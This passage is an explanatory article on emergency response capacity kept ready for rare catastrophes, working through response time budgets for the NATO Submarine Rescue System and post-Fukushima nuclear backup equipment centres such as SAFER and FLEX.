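# Standing emergency response capacity for rare catastrophic accidents

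## What standing response capacity is and when it can help

Standing response capacity is the equipment, trained people and agreed procedures that an organisation keeps ready before an emergency and can use at short notice. City fire brigades use theirs every day. Some organisations keep it for accidents so rare that the people on call may retire without seeing one. Navies keep rescue vehicles for the crews of sunken submarines. Nuclear operators store spare pumps and generators for a reactor that has lost its power supply. Competing oil companies share capping stacks, which are heavy assemblies of valves lowered onto a blown-out subsea well to shut it.

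### Prevention, limiting harm, response and recovery

People can prevent an accident, limit its harm in advance by design, respond while it unfolds, or recover from it afterwards. For a fuel tank, thick steel and regular inspection prevent a leak, and a wall around the tank keeps a leak from spreading. If the tank does leak, a crew with foam and pumps responds, and contractors dig out the soaked soil weeks later as part of the recovery. The United Nations made much the same distinctions in its 2016 disaster terminology, though it acknowledged that response overlaps with recovery because some work, such as housing people temporarily, can last a long time. It calls limiting harm in advance "mitigation", a word nuclear engineers also use for action during an accident.

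Organisations build standing response capacity before an accident so that they can use it during one. The United Nations calls this work preparedness, which includes contingency plans, stockpiles, training and field exercises. Organisations need it because of what the UN calls residual risk, the risk that remains even when effective measures to reduce it are in place.

Nuclear engineers have arranged these layers in an explicit order. The IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report by advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, ranks five levels of protection:

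1. Designers and builders use wide margins and high quality, so that faults are rare.
2. Control systems and monitoring catch abnormal operation and bring the plant back to normal.
3. Engineered safety systems deal with the accidents that the designers planned for.
4. In accidents worse than those, staff use whatever still works to save the reactor core, or at least to keep radioactive material inside the building.
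5. Authorities outside the plant protect the public, for example by sheltering or evacuating people.

The IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) still uses the same five levels. Standing response capacity belongs mainly to levels 4 and 5.

The 1996 advisers put prevention first because measures that keep a plant in its normal state are generally more effective and more predictable than measures to limit the damage later. Once a plant has left that state, it performs worse, and responders have to work with broken instruments and without power. This reasoning applies to more than reactors. The advisers also ruled out using accident management to excuse design deficiencies at the earlier levels, so a company can't justify building a weaker plant by paying for a rescue team. But they thought it inconsistent to dismiss emergency plans merely because the earlier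 levels looked strong, since no design can guarantee that an accident will stay within what its designers assumed.

A fire, flood or earthquake can start an accident and also disable the means of responding to it. A flood, for example, can disable a backup generator kept in a basement. This is the reason for pre-positioning, which means storing response equipment in advance where it can survive the cause of the accident and still arrive in time.

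### The response chain and the time window

A response has five steps. Somebody detects that something is wrong. Somebody with the authority to do so decides to act. People and equipment then mobilise, a step that runs from the alarm to their departure for the scene. They travel, and on arrival they act. The time window is the time between the start of the accident and the point after which a response no longer prevents the main harm. When the steps follow one another, the response succeeds only if

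detection + decision + mobilisation + travel + action < time window.

Suppose, with invented figures, that responders have 60 hours after an accident to finish their work. Detection takes 4 hours, the decision 6, mobilisation 12, the voyage 24 and the work on the scene 10, for a total of 56. If the managers wait overnight for better information and take 14 hours to decide, the total rises to 64 and the response fails, even though the equipment and crew perform as before. A faster ship that cut the voyage by 6 hours would bring the total back within the limit, at 58. Saving an hour has the same effect at any step, and a better telephone list can save one for less money than a better ship.

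Planners can also shorten the chain by letting steps overlap. A crew can load its equipment while managers are still confirming the alarm, though this will waste some journeys. Planners can also settle decisions beforehand. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes this method in *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, its 2007 guidance on what reactor staff do by hand after a fire. The guidance separates preventive actions, which operators take as soon as they have detected and located a fire, from reactive ones, for which they must first notice a fault and diagnose the remedy. Because the fire alone triggers many preventive actions, operators will sometimes take them needlessly, but they lose no time on diagnosis.

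Published response times often cover only part of the response chain. City fire services in North America work to a National Fire Protection Association standard. The City of Toronto's *NFPA Time Target Definitions* gives the targets: 1 minute 4 seconds to process the call, 1 minute 20 seconds for turnout and 4 minutes to travel, for a total of 6 minutes 24 seconds. Turnout is the brigade's mobilisation. According to Fire Fighting in Canada, firefighters have to drop other work, reach the engine, put on protective gear, board and strap themselves in during this step.

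Other cities measure response time over different intervals. The City of Boulder, in *Fire Department Emergency Response Time*, counts from the dispatcher's "hello" on the telephone to the firefighter's "hello" in person. Washington, DC's fire department, DC Fire and EMS, in *Measuring Response Time*, reports only the time from dispatch to arrival and leaves out call handling, which is another agency's job. Neither figure includes the time the fire burned before anyone called or the time the crew needs to put it out. The omission may be small for a kitchen fire, but detection could be the longest step in responding to an accident that nobody notices for a day.

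Nuclear analysts handle the early part of the chain more strictly. To find the margin, they take the whole window and subtract the delay before operators receive a cue (a signal that calls for action), the time to diagnose the problem and the time to carry out the remedy, as Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* explains. The NRC accordingly measures "available time" from the cue, not from the start of the accident. A plant can have a long window and very little available time if its alarm comes late.

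These durations vary, because weather changes the voyage and a tired crew works slowly. The NRC therefore distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. Completing a task within the available time once in three attempts shows that it is feasible. To call it reliable, the NRC wants different crews to repeat it under somewhat varying conditions with a high rate of success. The corresponding measure for a whole response is readiness, the probability that the capacity arrives in time and works when somebody calls on it. Readiness falls quickly as the number of steps that must succeed grows. If each of the five steps succeeds nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole response succeeds only about six times in ten (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

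### Why rare catastrophes are a special case

Every call a city fire brigade answers exercises the crew, the engine and the radio, and the crew is likely to discover a faulty pump at the next fire of any size. In *Beyond Katrina*, written after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, the Harvard crisis management scholars Howitt and Leonard call emergencies "routine" if they are of a predictable type, even if they are severe. Agencies can plan, train and stockpile for them. Responders with this kind of experience recognise the pattern almost at once and start the right measures without designing a response from scratch. Howitt and Leonard use "crisis" for an event that contains something new: an unfamiliar threat, a familiar one on an unprecedented scale, or a combination that nobody has met before. Plans that work well in routine emergencies can then be inadequate or even harmful.

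*Leadership in Routine Emergencies and Crises* (Howitt, Leonard and Giles, 2017) later treated the two as ends of a spectrum of novelty, using the Deepwater Horizon oil spill as its case. A sunken submarine or a blown-out well is hard to place on that spectrum. Hardly anyone alive has dealt with either accident, although engineers can describe both in advance in some detail, as they can a house fire. Standing capacity is meant to give responders the advantages of routine without the repetition that normally produces them, which raises four difficulties.

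Skill most obviously needs upkeep. Daily work does not maintain it, so the organisation has to create occasions for practice. The US government's *Homeland Security Exercise and Evaluation Program* (2020) defines an exercise as a planned activity, carried out through discussion or action, in which people develop, assess or validate their plans, procedures and capabilities. Exercises range from tabletop exercises, in which decision-makers talk through a scenario, to full-scale exercises, in which real teams deploy real equipment against a simulated accident. A fire brigade can compare its exercises with last week's fires, but a submarine rescue team has few real accidents to use for comparison.

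That shortage of cases also makes it hard to know which methods work. March, Sproull and Tamuz, in *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (1991), studied how organisations learn from infrequent events. They found a tension between members' desire to agree on what happened and their need to be right about it. Agreement is easier to reach, and a single accident rarely provides enough evidence to overturn a consensus. *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* is more pessimistic about individuals. It argues that rare events provoke wishful thinking and a retreat to prior beliefs, and that people who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn. But it also holds that deliberate efforts to learn bring significant benefits, which gives organisations some reason to investigate their exercises and near misses as seriously as their accidents.

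Cost is a different problem, because the equipment usually has no other use. A town doesn't have to buy enough fire engines for its worst day because it can borrow engines that its neighbours use on other days. Howitt and Leonard point out that fire services regularly invoke such mutual aid agreements. But no local government, and perhaps no state, could afford to hold enough in reserve for a large disaster that might never strike there. The reserve would sit idle most of the time, and Howitt and Leonard write that some people see this as a "strategic reserve" and others as "waste". Neighbours can't share a rescue submersible unless one of them owns one, so they have to start by sharing the purchase.

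Finally, the benefit may never appear. If an accident has a 1 in 100 chance of happening each year, the probability that an organisation prepares for it for thirty years and never faces it is 0.99³⁰, or about 74%. Without an accident, neither the people who pay for the capacity nor the people who run it can tell from results whether the equipment still works.

### Three conditions under which it can pay

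Standing capacity is useful only for accidents that meet three conditions. The harm must unfold slowly enough for people to interrupt it, a known action must be able to interrupt it, and people must be unable to improvise that action in time.

Reactor accidents often develop slowly enough for a response team to help. According to the IAEA advisers, investigations of severe accidents had shown that in most cases a substantial time passes between the first failure and the point at which nobody can prevent damage to the core. The plant's heat capacity provides part of this delay. The advisers also named an exception, the sudden failure of the steel reactor pressure vessel that holds the core. Precautions against that accident have to be taken beforehand, through the choice of materials, periodic inspection and the siting of the plant, and money spent on a rescue team for it would be wasted,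 however good the team.

Responders need to know what to do as well as have time to do it. Engineers know that an overheating reactor core needs cooling, so they can buy pumps and hoses years ahead. They cannot do the same for an accident whose remedy is unknown. Howitt and Leonard (2012) describe the problem in a true crisis as "What do we do when no one knows what to do?" Their answer is improvisation and collaboration among people who each know part of the problem. An organisation can prepare for this by deciding who will lead and how to reach outside experts, but it should expect less from such preparation than from tested equipment with a known use.

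The condition on improvisation is the easiest to overlook. If responders can hire, borrow or build what they need in time, storing it in advance adds cost and little benefit. The evacuation of New Orleans is a middle case. Many residents had no car, and Howitt and Leonard count the vehicles to move them among the resources that governments should have arranged in advance. A city need not keep idle buses for this, because other people already run them. Contracts, a list of drivers and a plan for collecting passengers might be enough. A device that would have to be designed and built from scratch calls for the full expense of a standing stock.

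Together, the conditions on speed and improvisation mean that the window must be longer than a prepared response takes and shorter than an improvised one takes. In the invented case above, the prepared team needed 56 hours. If a team starting from nothing would need three weeks, the standing capacity changes the outcome only when the window is between 56 hours and three weeks. Both teams would fail if the window were ten minutes and succeed if it were two months. Even within that range, the accident must be probable and harmful enough to justify the years of upkeep.

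## Submarine rescue: the time available and the time needed

When a submarine sinks and its hull holds, the survivors shut themselves into the compartments still dry. They can leave through a hatch in escape suits and float to the surface, or wait for a rescue vehicle. The US Navy prefers rescue in most situations, according to *A Critical Review of Casualties from Non-Combat Submarine Incidents* (Whybourn, Fothergill and colleagues, 2019), a medical review for that navy. The time available for rescue is then how long the survivors can keep their air breathable.

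### What limits survival

Whybourn and colleagues counted 56 accidental sinkings of crewed submarines between 1939 and 2017, excluding small research and rescue submersibles. Nobody could have survived 11 of these, because the submarine was destroyed at once or sank quickly in deep water. At least some of the crew survived the initial accident in the other 45. Most sinkings happen in fairly shallow water near ports, where collisions are more likely and where crews open hatches, dive and test repairs.

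For survivors in a submarine on the seabed, carbon dioxide is usually a more urgent problem than lack of oxygen. They breathe it out continuously, and the machinery that normally removes it has probably lost power. Crews instead hang up curtains filled with lithium hydroxide, a chemical that absorbs the gas. People can adapt to levels of 1 to 3%. Several hours above 3% cause severe headaches and difficulty concentrating, levels above 5% cause confusion, and 10% kills within a few hours. US Navy guidance tells survivors to consider escape once the level passes 3% and to have everyone out before it reaches 6%, so the time available for a rescue can run out while the whole crew is still alive.

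Oxygen comes from "candles", blocks of a chemical that releases the gas as it burns. US submarines carry enough candles for seven days. The candles also give off heat, chlorine and carbon monoxide, and a faulty one can start a fire.

Flooding shortens the time a crew can survive by compressing the remaining air. The effect of a gas on the body depends roughly on its partial pressure, which is its share of the air multiplied by the total pressure. At five times surface pressure, 2% carbon dioxide affects the body much as 10% does at the surface. Rescue planners have taken five atmospheres as the highest pressure at which a crew could survive until help came. An experiment described in the US Navy's *NMRC Seeks to Improve Disabled Submarine Rescue Survival* (2019) casts doubt on that. Researchers used a surrogate model because the test was too dangerous for people. At five atmospheres, no subject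 lived beyond 55 hours, although the rescue plan allowed 72 hours. The researchers wanted to repeat the work in a second model before drawing firm conclusions, and they did not test lower pressures.

Cold may matter less than planners once assumed. In French, Swedish and Norwegian trials, the air inside the submarine settled at about 14°C, which a crew with dry clothing and food can tolerate. Planners had expected it to cool to the temperature of the sea, often about 4°C, within 48 hours. In a US trial with more people aboard, in water at 15°C, the temperature inside rose to nearly 29.5°C in four days, and the organisers stopped the trial because of the risk of heat injury.

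The US Navy's goal is for a crew to be able to survive for seven days, or 168 hours. This assumes that the survivors can reach their stores and that no fire or chemical leak has poisoned the air. After a violent accident, survival time could be a few hours.

### The NATO Submarine Rescue System

The UK, France and Norway jointly own the NATO Submarine Rescue System, which entered service in the years after the Russian submarine *Kursk* sank in 2000. It is based at the Clyde naval base in Scotland, and a contractor, JFD, maintains it. The Royal Navy (2026) puts the trained team at more than 150 people, including divers and medics from the three navies, nurses and JFD staff.

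The owners wanted to cover the whole world with one set of equipment, so they made it light enough to transport by air. The UK government's *NATO Submarine Rescue System conducts Exercise Flying Fish* (2026) gives the load as 350 tonnes, which takes 27 lorries and several aircraft to move. The system has no ship of its own, so the team has to find a vessel that can carry the equipment at the port nearest the accident, and fix everything to its deck. Sweden keeps its rescue submersible on a dedicated ship. A Swedish submarine commander told Forces News, in *When Silent Service goes silent*, that his navy never puts to sea without rescue available. This kind of pre-positioning suits a navy that sails mostly in nearby waters, but the British navy would need such ships in several oceans.

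A small remotely operated vehicle travels ahead of the main load. The Royal Navy's *Submarine Rescue System heads to Norway for major exercise* (2017) gives a target of 52 hours for getting it to the submarine. The vehicle surveys the wreck, prepares the site and delivers pods of food, water and medical supplies. If the pods also hold fresh absorbent or oxygen candles, the crew can survive longer, which can help as much as rescuers arriving earlier.

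The crewed rescue vehicle, *Nemo*, which can dive to 610 metres, follows. Its pilots land it on the submarine's escape hatch, its crew match the pressure on both sides, and up to 15 survivors climb in. After *Nemo* returns to the ship, the team connects it to pressure chambers on deck so that the survivors can move across at constant pressure, a process known as transfer under pressure. Medics can then lower the pressure over many hours. Anyone who has spent a day or so in compressed air has absorbed extra nitrogen, which forms bubbles in the blood and tissues if the pressure drops suddenly. Whybourn and colleagues put the risk of the resulting decompression sickness at about 50% for people brought straight up from three atmospheres and 80% from five.

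A navy can also ask other countries for rescue equipment. After the *Kursk* disaster, navies set up the International Submarine Escape and Rescue Liaison Office (ISMERLO) to coordinate such help worldwide. The NATO and US systems back each other up under an agreement, according to the Royal Navy's *Submarine Rescue Exercise is hosted at HM Naval Base Clyde* (2018).

### A budget for the first 96 hours

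The published figures of 72 and 96 hours for the system cover different periods. *Submarine Rescue Decompression Procedure from Hyperbaric Exposures up to 6 Bar* (Blatteau, Hugon and colleagues, 2013) gives the formal requirement that the system be able to take in its first survivors within 72 hours of the start of mobilisation. Whybourn and colleagues give the international aim as a first rescue within 96 hours of the sinking. The two are consistent if the alarm and the decision to mobilise take no more than a day in total. The Royal Navy has also used 72 hours for transporting the equipment anywhere in the world, and The Washington Times (2024) reported 96 hours for deploying it anywhere. Neither of these figures gives the time to the first rescue. The 96 hours from the sinking is the figure to compare with seven days of stores, because both periods start at the sinking.

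*Submarine Escape, Survivability and Rescue*, a US Navy presentation (Mohundro, 2018), lists the steps within the 96 hours but not how long each should take. The hours below are invented. They assume a submarine 300 nautical miles from a foreign port and are chosen so that the rescue only just meets both targets.

| Step | Hours | Hours since the sinking |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the loss, raise the alarm, call out the system | 24 | 24 |
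| Drive to the airfield and load the aircraft | 10 | 34 |
| Fly, unload and drive to the port | 14 | 48 |
| Fix the equipment to the ship | 18 | 66 |
| Sail to the submarine at about 14 knots | 22 | 88 |
| Launch, dive, dock and open the hatch | 8 | 96 |

Moving the equipment and fitting it to the ship take 64 of the 96 hours, and the dive takes 8. Other ships and aircraft search for the submarine in the meantime, so the search adds no time unless it is still going on when the rescue ship arrives. Doubling the distance at sea would delay the first rescue to hour 118, and waiting a day for a suitable ship would delay it to hour 120. Both would miss the official target, but a crew with seven days of stores could still be alive.

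The time taken to raise the alarm varies most. A submarine on patrol hides, so its headquarters may learn of an accident only when the crew miss a scheduled report. Submarines carry emergency beacons that send their position to a satellite, but navies have to weigh these against the risk that they will reveal a hidden submarine. If a beacon cut the first step in the table from 24 hours to 4, the first survivors would leave at hour 76. A faster aircraft could not save as much time, because flying, unloading and driving to the port together take only 14 hours.

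Waiting for permissions can also use up the available time. *UK SMERAS*, a Royal Navy presentation by Fillmore, describes a scenario in which a British submarine sinks in the Mediterranean. The response needs police escorts, access to airfields, diplomatic and customs clearance, and nurses from the health service. A delay in any department could lengthen the time to first rescue. Fillmore writes that Britain treated submarine rescue as the navy's problem until 2018. The chief of the defence staff issued a formal directive to the whole of defence in 2019, and orders to the supporting forces followed in 2021.

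Earlier response times help show how much air transport and planning can achieve. The National Research Council's *Review of Submarine Escape Action Levels for Selected Chemicals* (2002) noted that the US Navy's only deep rescue vehicle at the time could take up to 10 days to reach a site. At that pace, a crew with stores for seven days would have run out before it arrived.

### From the first survivor to the last

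Time to first rescue measures only how long the first group waits, and most of the crew waits longer. If 100 survivors are at normal pressure and *Nemo* needs four hours for each round trip, it makes seven trips, and the last group leaves the submarine at about hour 120.

At five atmospheres, the pressure chambers become the bottleneck because they hold 72 people and decompression is slow. Blatteau and colleagues tested a decompression procedure on trained military divers and medical staff. It took 56 hours 40 minutes for the 14 subjects at five atmospheres and 60 hours for the 12 at six. Nobody had serious decompression sickness or lung damage, but the subjects were healthy and had spent only 12 hours at full pressure, whereas a trapped crew might have spent several days in foul air.

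In the example, 28 people would have to stay in the submarine until a chamber was free. If the 72 places are split equally between the two chambers, the first fills at about hour 106 and empties at about hour 163. That is only five hours before the seven days are up, and no subject in the US experiment survived beyond 55 hours. However, the people left below use up their absorbent more slowly once the others have gone, and medics can shorten the decompression by accepting more cases of decompression sickness. Decompression time also depends heavily on pressure, and from two atmospheres it is only 14 to 16 hours. Even so, extra chamber capacity could save more people in this case than a quicker flight.

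### What the exercises test and what they cost

NATO rehearses submarine rescue every three years in Exercise Dynamic Monarch. The 2024 edition ran from 8 to 19 September near Arendal, Norway. According to ISMERLO's *Exercise DYNAMIC MONARCH 24*, about 750 people from ten countries took part, with two submarines, seven surface vessels, aircraft and a medical team of more than 125. The NATO, Swedish and Turkish rescue systems all operated from ships. The 36 exercises in the water and four mass evacuations included supply deliveries by pod, dockings in which people moved between the vessels, and one person's escape from a submarine on the seabed. Naval News' *NATO Submarine Rescue System (NSRS) mobilized for Dynamic Monarch exercise*, a release by JFD, adds that *Nemo* docked with both a Swedish and a Norwegian submarine.

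ISMERLO reported that the exercise met all its objectives, which is good evidence that the vehicles fit other navies' hatches and that crews can work together in cold water. It is weaker evidence about the 96 hours, because everyone knew the date and place in advance and ISMERLO published no response times. The medical part may also be easier in an exercise than in a real accident. The Royal Navy's *Nemo finds sunken subs in massive NATO rescue exercise* (2017) describes a NATO exercise in which the "casualties" spent four hours decompressing, a small fraction of the time needed after exposure to five atmospheres.

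Other exercises have tested the transport. For Exercise Northern Sun in 2017, about 25 lorries took the equipment to Prestwick airport, aircraft flew it to Norway, and a second convoy carried it to a Norwegian coastguard ship. The Royal Navy wrote at the time that the team had achieved its 72-hour transport target in training. In Exercise Flying Fish, which the UK government reported in September 2026, police forces escorted the convoy from Glasgow to RAF Brize Norton in southern England. There a specialist team loaded *Nemo* into a full-size replica of a C-17's cargo deck. The team also loaded some of the heaviest support equipment into a replica of the cargo deck of an A400M, an aircraft that the system had not used before. The exercise tested the fit and the loading but did not include a flight.

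A separate exercise in 2026, RESCUEX East, covered the sea leg. In Ocean News' *JFD Demonstrates NSRS End-to-End Mobilization in RESCUEX East* (2026), the contractor, JFD, describes a call-out, a timed loading onto a Norwegian ship at Rosyth in Scotland and a voyage to Norway, followed by a dive below 600 metres and dockings with targets on the seabed. Volunteers then went through a transfer under pressure. JFD says every phase met its target time but gives neither the targets nor the times. Because JFD is paid to keep the system ready, an independent observer's log would be stronger evidence.

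That work costs £63 million over five years from the summer of 2023, or £12.6 million a year for the three owners together, with an option to extend the contract to nine years, according to Shephard Media's *JFD nets NATO submarine rescue system contract*. The build contract was worth £47 million, according to *Underwater Rescue* by Luke, an engineer at Rolls-Royce, which led the construction. Five years of support therefore cost more than the equipment did, though inflation accounts for part of the difference. The annual figure may also exclude substantial costs, such as the pay of naval divers and medics and the use of military aircraft.

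### Five accidents

Whybourn and colleagues found only one successful rescue from a sunken submarine in their 78 years of data, again excluding small submersibles. Most survivors had abandoned ship while the submarine was still afloat. But 16.9% of the crew members who survived the initial accident later died on board before they could escape or anyone could reach them, and these are the people a rescue system is meant to save.

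The successful rescue was of the USS *Squalus*, which sank off the New England coast on 23 May 1939. Of the 59 men aboard, 26 died in the flooded rear compartments, as *How the Men on a Navy Submarine Survived After Sinking 240 Feet* recounts. The navy brought up the other 33 in a rescue chamber, a steel bell that seals onto the hatch. This capacity very probably changed the outcome. The submarine was soon missed, it lay about 73 metres down, and the chamber already existed. Before then, the US Navy's only method of rescue had been to raise the whole submarine before the air ran out. According to the Naval Undersea Museum's *Saving Submariners*, that method saved two men between 1900 and 1930, while 84 escaped on their own. Some of the *Squalus* crew might also have escaped, but no one had ever rescued a crew from deeper than 60 feet (18 metres).

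Rescuers also saved all seven men aboard the *AS-28*, a small Russian submersible that became caught in nets and cables off Kamchatka in August 2005. Britain flew out a remotely operated vehicle, which cut the submersible free after about three days. The men would probably have suffocated otherwise. It helped that the hull was intact and that the Russians knew where the submersible was and asked for foreign help early. The rescuers had to cut cables but did not have to dock with a hatch or decompress a crew, so a light vehicle was enough.

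The *Kursk* is the hardest case to judge. Two explosions sank it in the Barents Sea in August 2000 with 118 men aboard, and a few survivors gathered in a compartment at the stern. Russian rescue vessels failed to reach them. Luke writes that Russia accepted British and Norwegian help four days after the sinking, and that when divers reached the hatch, at a depth of 110 metres, they found the compartment flooded. Russian investigators concluded that the survivors had lived only for hours, though others have disputed this. If the investigators are right, no system that needs 72 hours to arrive could have saved the men, and their best chance was the Russian equipment nearby, which failed. If the men lived for several days, an immediate request for foreign help might have saved them.

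No rescue vehicle could have helped the crews of the Argentine *San Juan* in 2017 or the Indonesian *Nanggala* in 2021. Both submarines broke up, and their wrecks lie at about 900 and 840 metres, well below the 610 metres that the rescue vehicle *Nemo* can reach. Only prevention, or an earlier return to the surface, could have saved the 97 people aboard. The search teams could not know this at the time, because a missed report is the first sign both of an implosion and of a crew waiting on the seabed. If navies waited for proof of survivors before loading rescue equipment onto aircraft, they would arrive too late to save crews who had survived.

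## Backup equipment for nuclear plants

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it shuts down because radioactive material in its fuel continues to decay. If the cooling water boils away and isn't replaced, the fuel overheats and melts, so the time available to respond depends on how long some source of cooling keeps working. Unlike submarine rescuers, planners know every possible accident site, so they can choose the roads, measure the pipes and agree on the plugs years in advance. The US and French industries began doing this on a national scale after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan in March 2011.

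### What failed at Fukushima

*Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2011) describes the first days of the accident in detail. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), the US nuclear industry's own safety body, wrote the report using information mostly from TEPCO, the company that ran the plant.

An earthquake cut the plant's outside power at 14:46 on 11 March. The three reactors then running shut down automatically, and emergency diesel generators started. The tsunami began to arrive 41 minutes later. Its waves reached 14 to 15 metres, but the plant's designers had allowed for only 5.7. By 15:41 five of the six reactors had lost all alternating current, which drives the main cooling pumps. Two had also lost their batteries, which should have lasted eight hours. At units 2 and 4, the flood disabled the switchgear for generators that stood safely above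 ground. A generator and enough of its wiring survived only at unit 6, and staff used that generator to cool units 5 and 6.

Responders had very different amounts of time to act at the three reactors that had been running. At unit 1, the water may have fallen below the top of the fuel about three hours after the earthquake, and damage may have started an hour and a half later. Steam-driven pumps kept unit 3 cool for about 36 hours and unit 2 for about 70. Both then went more than six hours without water, and their fuel was also damaged.

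TEPCO and the government sent for portable generators on the first day. Traffic and damaged roads delayed the lorries, and the generators were too heavy for helicopters. The first ones arrived late that evening, but the flood had wrecked the equipment for distributing power around the plant. Workers found some undamaged pumps at unit 2. Forty people dragged a 200-metre cable weighing more than a ton through the debris and connected it at 15:30 the next day. Six minutes later, hydrogen exploded in unit 1, and debris damaged the cable, the generator and the hoses workers had laid out for seawater.

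The plant also had three fire engines that could pump water into a reactor. The tsunami wrecked one, and a broken road cut off another. A displaced fuel tank blocked one road for the third, and a security gate that would not open without power blocked the other, so workers broke through a different gate. But the pressure inside unit 1 had risen to about eight atmospheres, too high for a fire engine to pump against. Little water went in until workers released the pressure at about 14:30 on 12 March. They had no procedure for releasing it without power and no engine-driven air compressor ready to open the valves.

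In *La Force d'Action Rapide Nucleaire* (2019), EDF, which runs France's reactors, observed that TEPCO's head office had improvised its help at Fukushima, that outside organisations had been called in one after another, and that several reactors had needed help at the same time. It also noted that the flow from a single fire engine is enough to cool a reactor that has shut down. The known remedy therefore needed only ordinary equipment, but that equipment had to reach the reactor in time and be compatible with it.

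### FLEX and its three phases

In March 2012 the NRC, the US regulator, ordered plants to prepare for the loss of power and cooling in events worse than their designers had assumed. The industry's answer is called FLEX, short for "diverse and flexible coping strategies". Each plant works out which of five kinds of hazard could strike it: earthquakes, floods, high winds, extreme cold and extreme heat. It must then be able to keep the reactor core and the spent fuel pool cool, and the containment building intact, in three phases:

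1. Staff rely on equipment already installed in the plant, such as batteries and steam-driven pumps.
2. They bring out portable pumps and generators stored on the site.
3. Equipment from elsewhere arrives to back these up until the plant's own systems work again.

Each phase has to last long enough for the next to start. In 2019 the NRC wrote the main requirements, including help from off site, into a permanent rule.

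At the opening of the first national equipment centre, a US utility's chief executive said that such a centre would have changed the outcome at Fukushima (World Nuclear News, *First base for US emergency response*, 2014). INPO's times only partly support this. Equipment that arrived 24 hours after a call on the first afternoon would have reached unit 1 about 20 hours after its fuel began to fail. It would have reached unit 3 with about half a day to spare and unit 2 with nearly two days, though workers would still have needed undamaged places to connect it. Only the first two phases could have saved unit 1. Saving it might also have helped the other units, because the explosion there destroyed the new cable.

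In *Fukushima Five Years Later*, Pacilio writes that US nuclear operators updated their mutual aid agreements so that they could move portable equipment between plants. He was then chief operating officer of Exelon Generation, the country's largest nuclear operator.

### What the national centres hold, and where

The third phase depends on two warehouses, one in Tolleson, near Phoenix, and one in Memphis. SAFER, an alliance between the engineering company AREVA and PEICo, runs them for all US operators. PEICo is a membership company that had already spent thirty years storing expensive spare parts for nuclear utilities. SAFER's managers, Mundy and Brush, explained its design in *National SAFER Response Centers* (2014).

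To decide how many reactors to equip at once, SAFER grouped the country's plants into regions exposed to the same hurricanes, tornadoes, earthquakes or floods, and concluded that a single event would affect at most four reactors. Each centre therefore holds enough equipment for four reactors, plus one extra pump or generator of each type so that maintenance doesn't reduce the number ready. The Nuclear Energy Institute (2014), the industry's policy organisation, describes this as five full sets at each centre, with four ready to move at all times.

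The companies chose the equipment by survey. If at least 70% of reactors needed an item, all the operators paid for it, in equal shares per reactor. Smaller groups bought the rest, including water treatment units and machines that add boron to cooling water to help keep the nuclear reaction from restarting. The common stock has four types of pump, because no single type can supply both high pressure and high flow. They range from one that delivers 60 US gallons (about 230 litres) a minute at 2,000 pounds per square inch to one that delivers 5,000 gallons a minute at 150 pounds per square inch. One of the intermediate types supplies 500 gallons a minute at roughly four times the pressure that the fire engines at Fukushima could not pump against.

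SAFER chose Memphis and Phoenix so that no single event would be likely to disable both centres. Either can supply any plant in the country. SAFER's control centre in Lynchburg, Virginia, has a backup in Birmingham, Alabama, for the same reason. Storing the equipment far from the plants protects it from whatever struck the plant, but delivery takes most of a day, so each plant has to rely on its own portable equipment until then.

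The same trade-off applies to the last stage of the journey. Each plant has to choose an off-site staging area, normally 25 to 35 miles (40 to 56 km) away, where crews can unload and prepare equipment. SAFER can reasonably expect telephones and radios to work normally beyond 25 miles, and a helicopter can deliver its load from within 35 miles without running out of fuel. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Energy Industry Developing Regional Response Centers to Deliver Emergency Equipment* (2012) adds that the conditions that caused the emergency are less likely to interfere at that distance.

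SAFER also limited each item to about 8,000 pounds (3.6 tonnes), the load that a medium-lift Sikorsky S-61 helicopter can carry without losing range. The limit addresses a problem met in Japan, where no helicopter could lift the generators. It also seems to have changed the choice of equipment. In 2012 the industry planned to keep large diesel generators in additional warehouses because nobody could deliver them by air, but the 2014 stock consists of turbine generators with separate fuel tanks.

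### Delivery and connection

A plant that needs help telephones a duty officer, who is available at all hours. Staff reach the control centre and the warehouse within an hour and decide which centre will send the equipment. Lorries averaging 45 miles an hour can reach a plant up to about 720 miles away within 16 hours, which leaves eight hours for everything else. For longer distances, SAFER flies the equipment to an airport and takes it the rest of the way by road.

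SAFER contracts with FedEx Custom Critical to transport its equipment instead of owning a fleet. The company guarantees lorries and aircraft at any time and also uses independent owner-drivers in case of a strike. In Phoenix, the equipment sits on trailers that already have their labels and shipping papers, according to Fox 5 DC's *Nuclear response team based in the valley* (2016).

Helicopters are harder to guarantee. Commercial operators try to keep theirs hired out every day, so a particular helicopter could be anywhere in North America. SAFER approaches several companies at once. Pacilio says five have contracts, and the plant can also ask its state's National Guard and, through the NRC, the US military. SAFER starts looking for a helicopter before anyone has assessed the roads, and puts it on standby if the roads are open.

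Every plant has its own response plan, which lists the staging areas, driving routes, equipment, and duties of SAFER and the plant. Crews also have flight plans over built-up areas ready for quick approval.

The industry agreed on standard hose and cable connections for the shared equipment. Plants adopted them for their own portable equipment too, so sites can lend it to each other more easily. Standard plugs would have solved only part of the problem at Fukushima, where the main obstacle was flooded switchgear. SAFER also sends cables and its own distribution panel, but a plant still needs connection points and pumps that survive the event. SAFER technicians stay with the equipment and train plant staff to run it.

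The 24-hour target covers only the time from the plant's request to the arrival of the first item on site. It excludes the time before the request and the time needed to deliver the other items and connect them. Mundy and Brush describe the general timeline as a planning basis, not a set of hard requirements. To test the plan, SAFER simulated deliveries to Three Mile Island by road and to the Surry plant in Virginia by air, with a pump already waiting at or near each plant. It timed the loading of lorries and an aircraft separately. These trials checked the main parts of the delivery process but not one continuous run from warehouse to reactor.

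### France's rapid action force

EDF announced its nuclear rapid action force, known by its French initials as FARN, six weeks after the tsunami. The US centres mainly send equipment, with a few technicians, while FARN also sends a team that can help run the plant.

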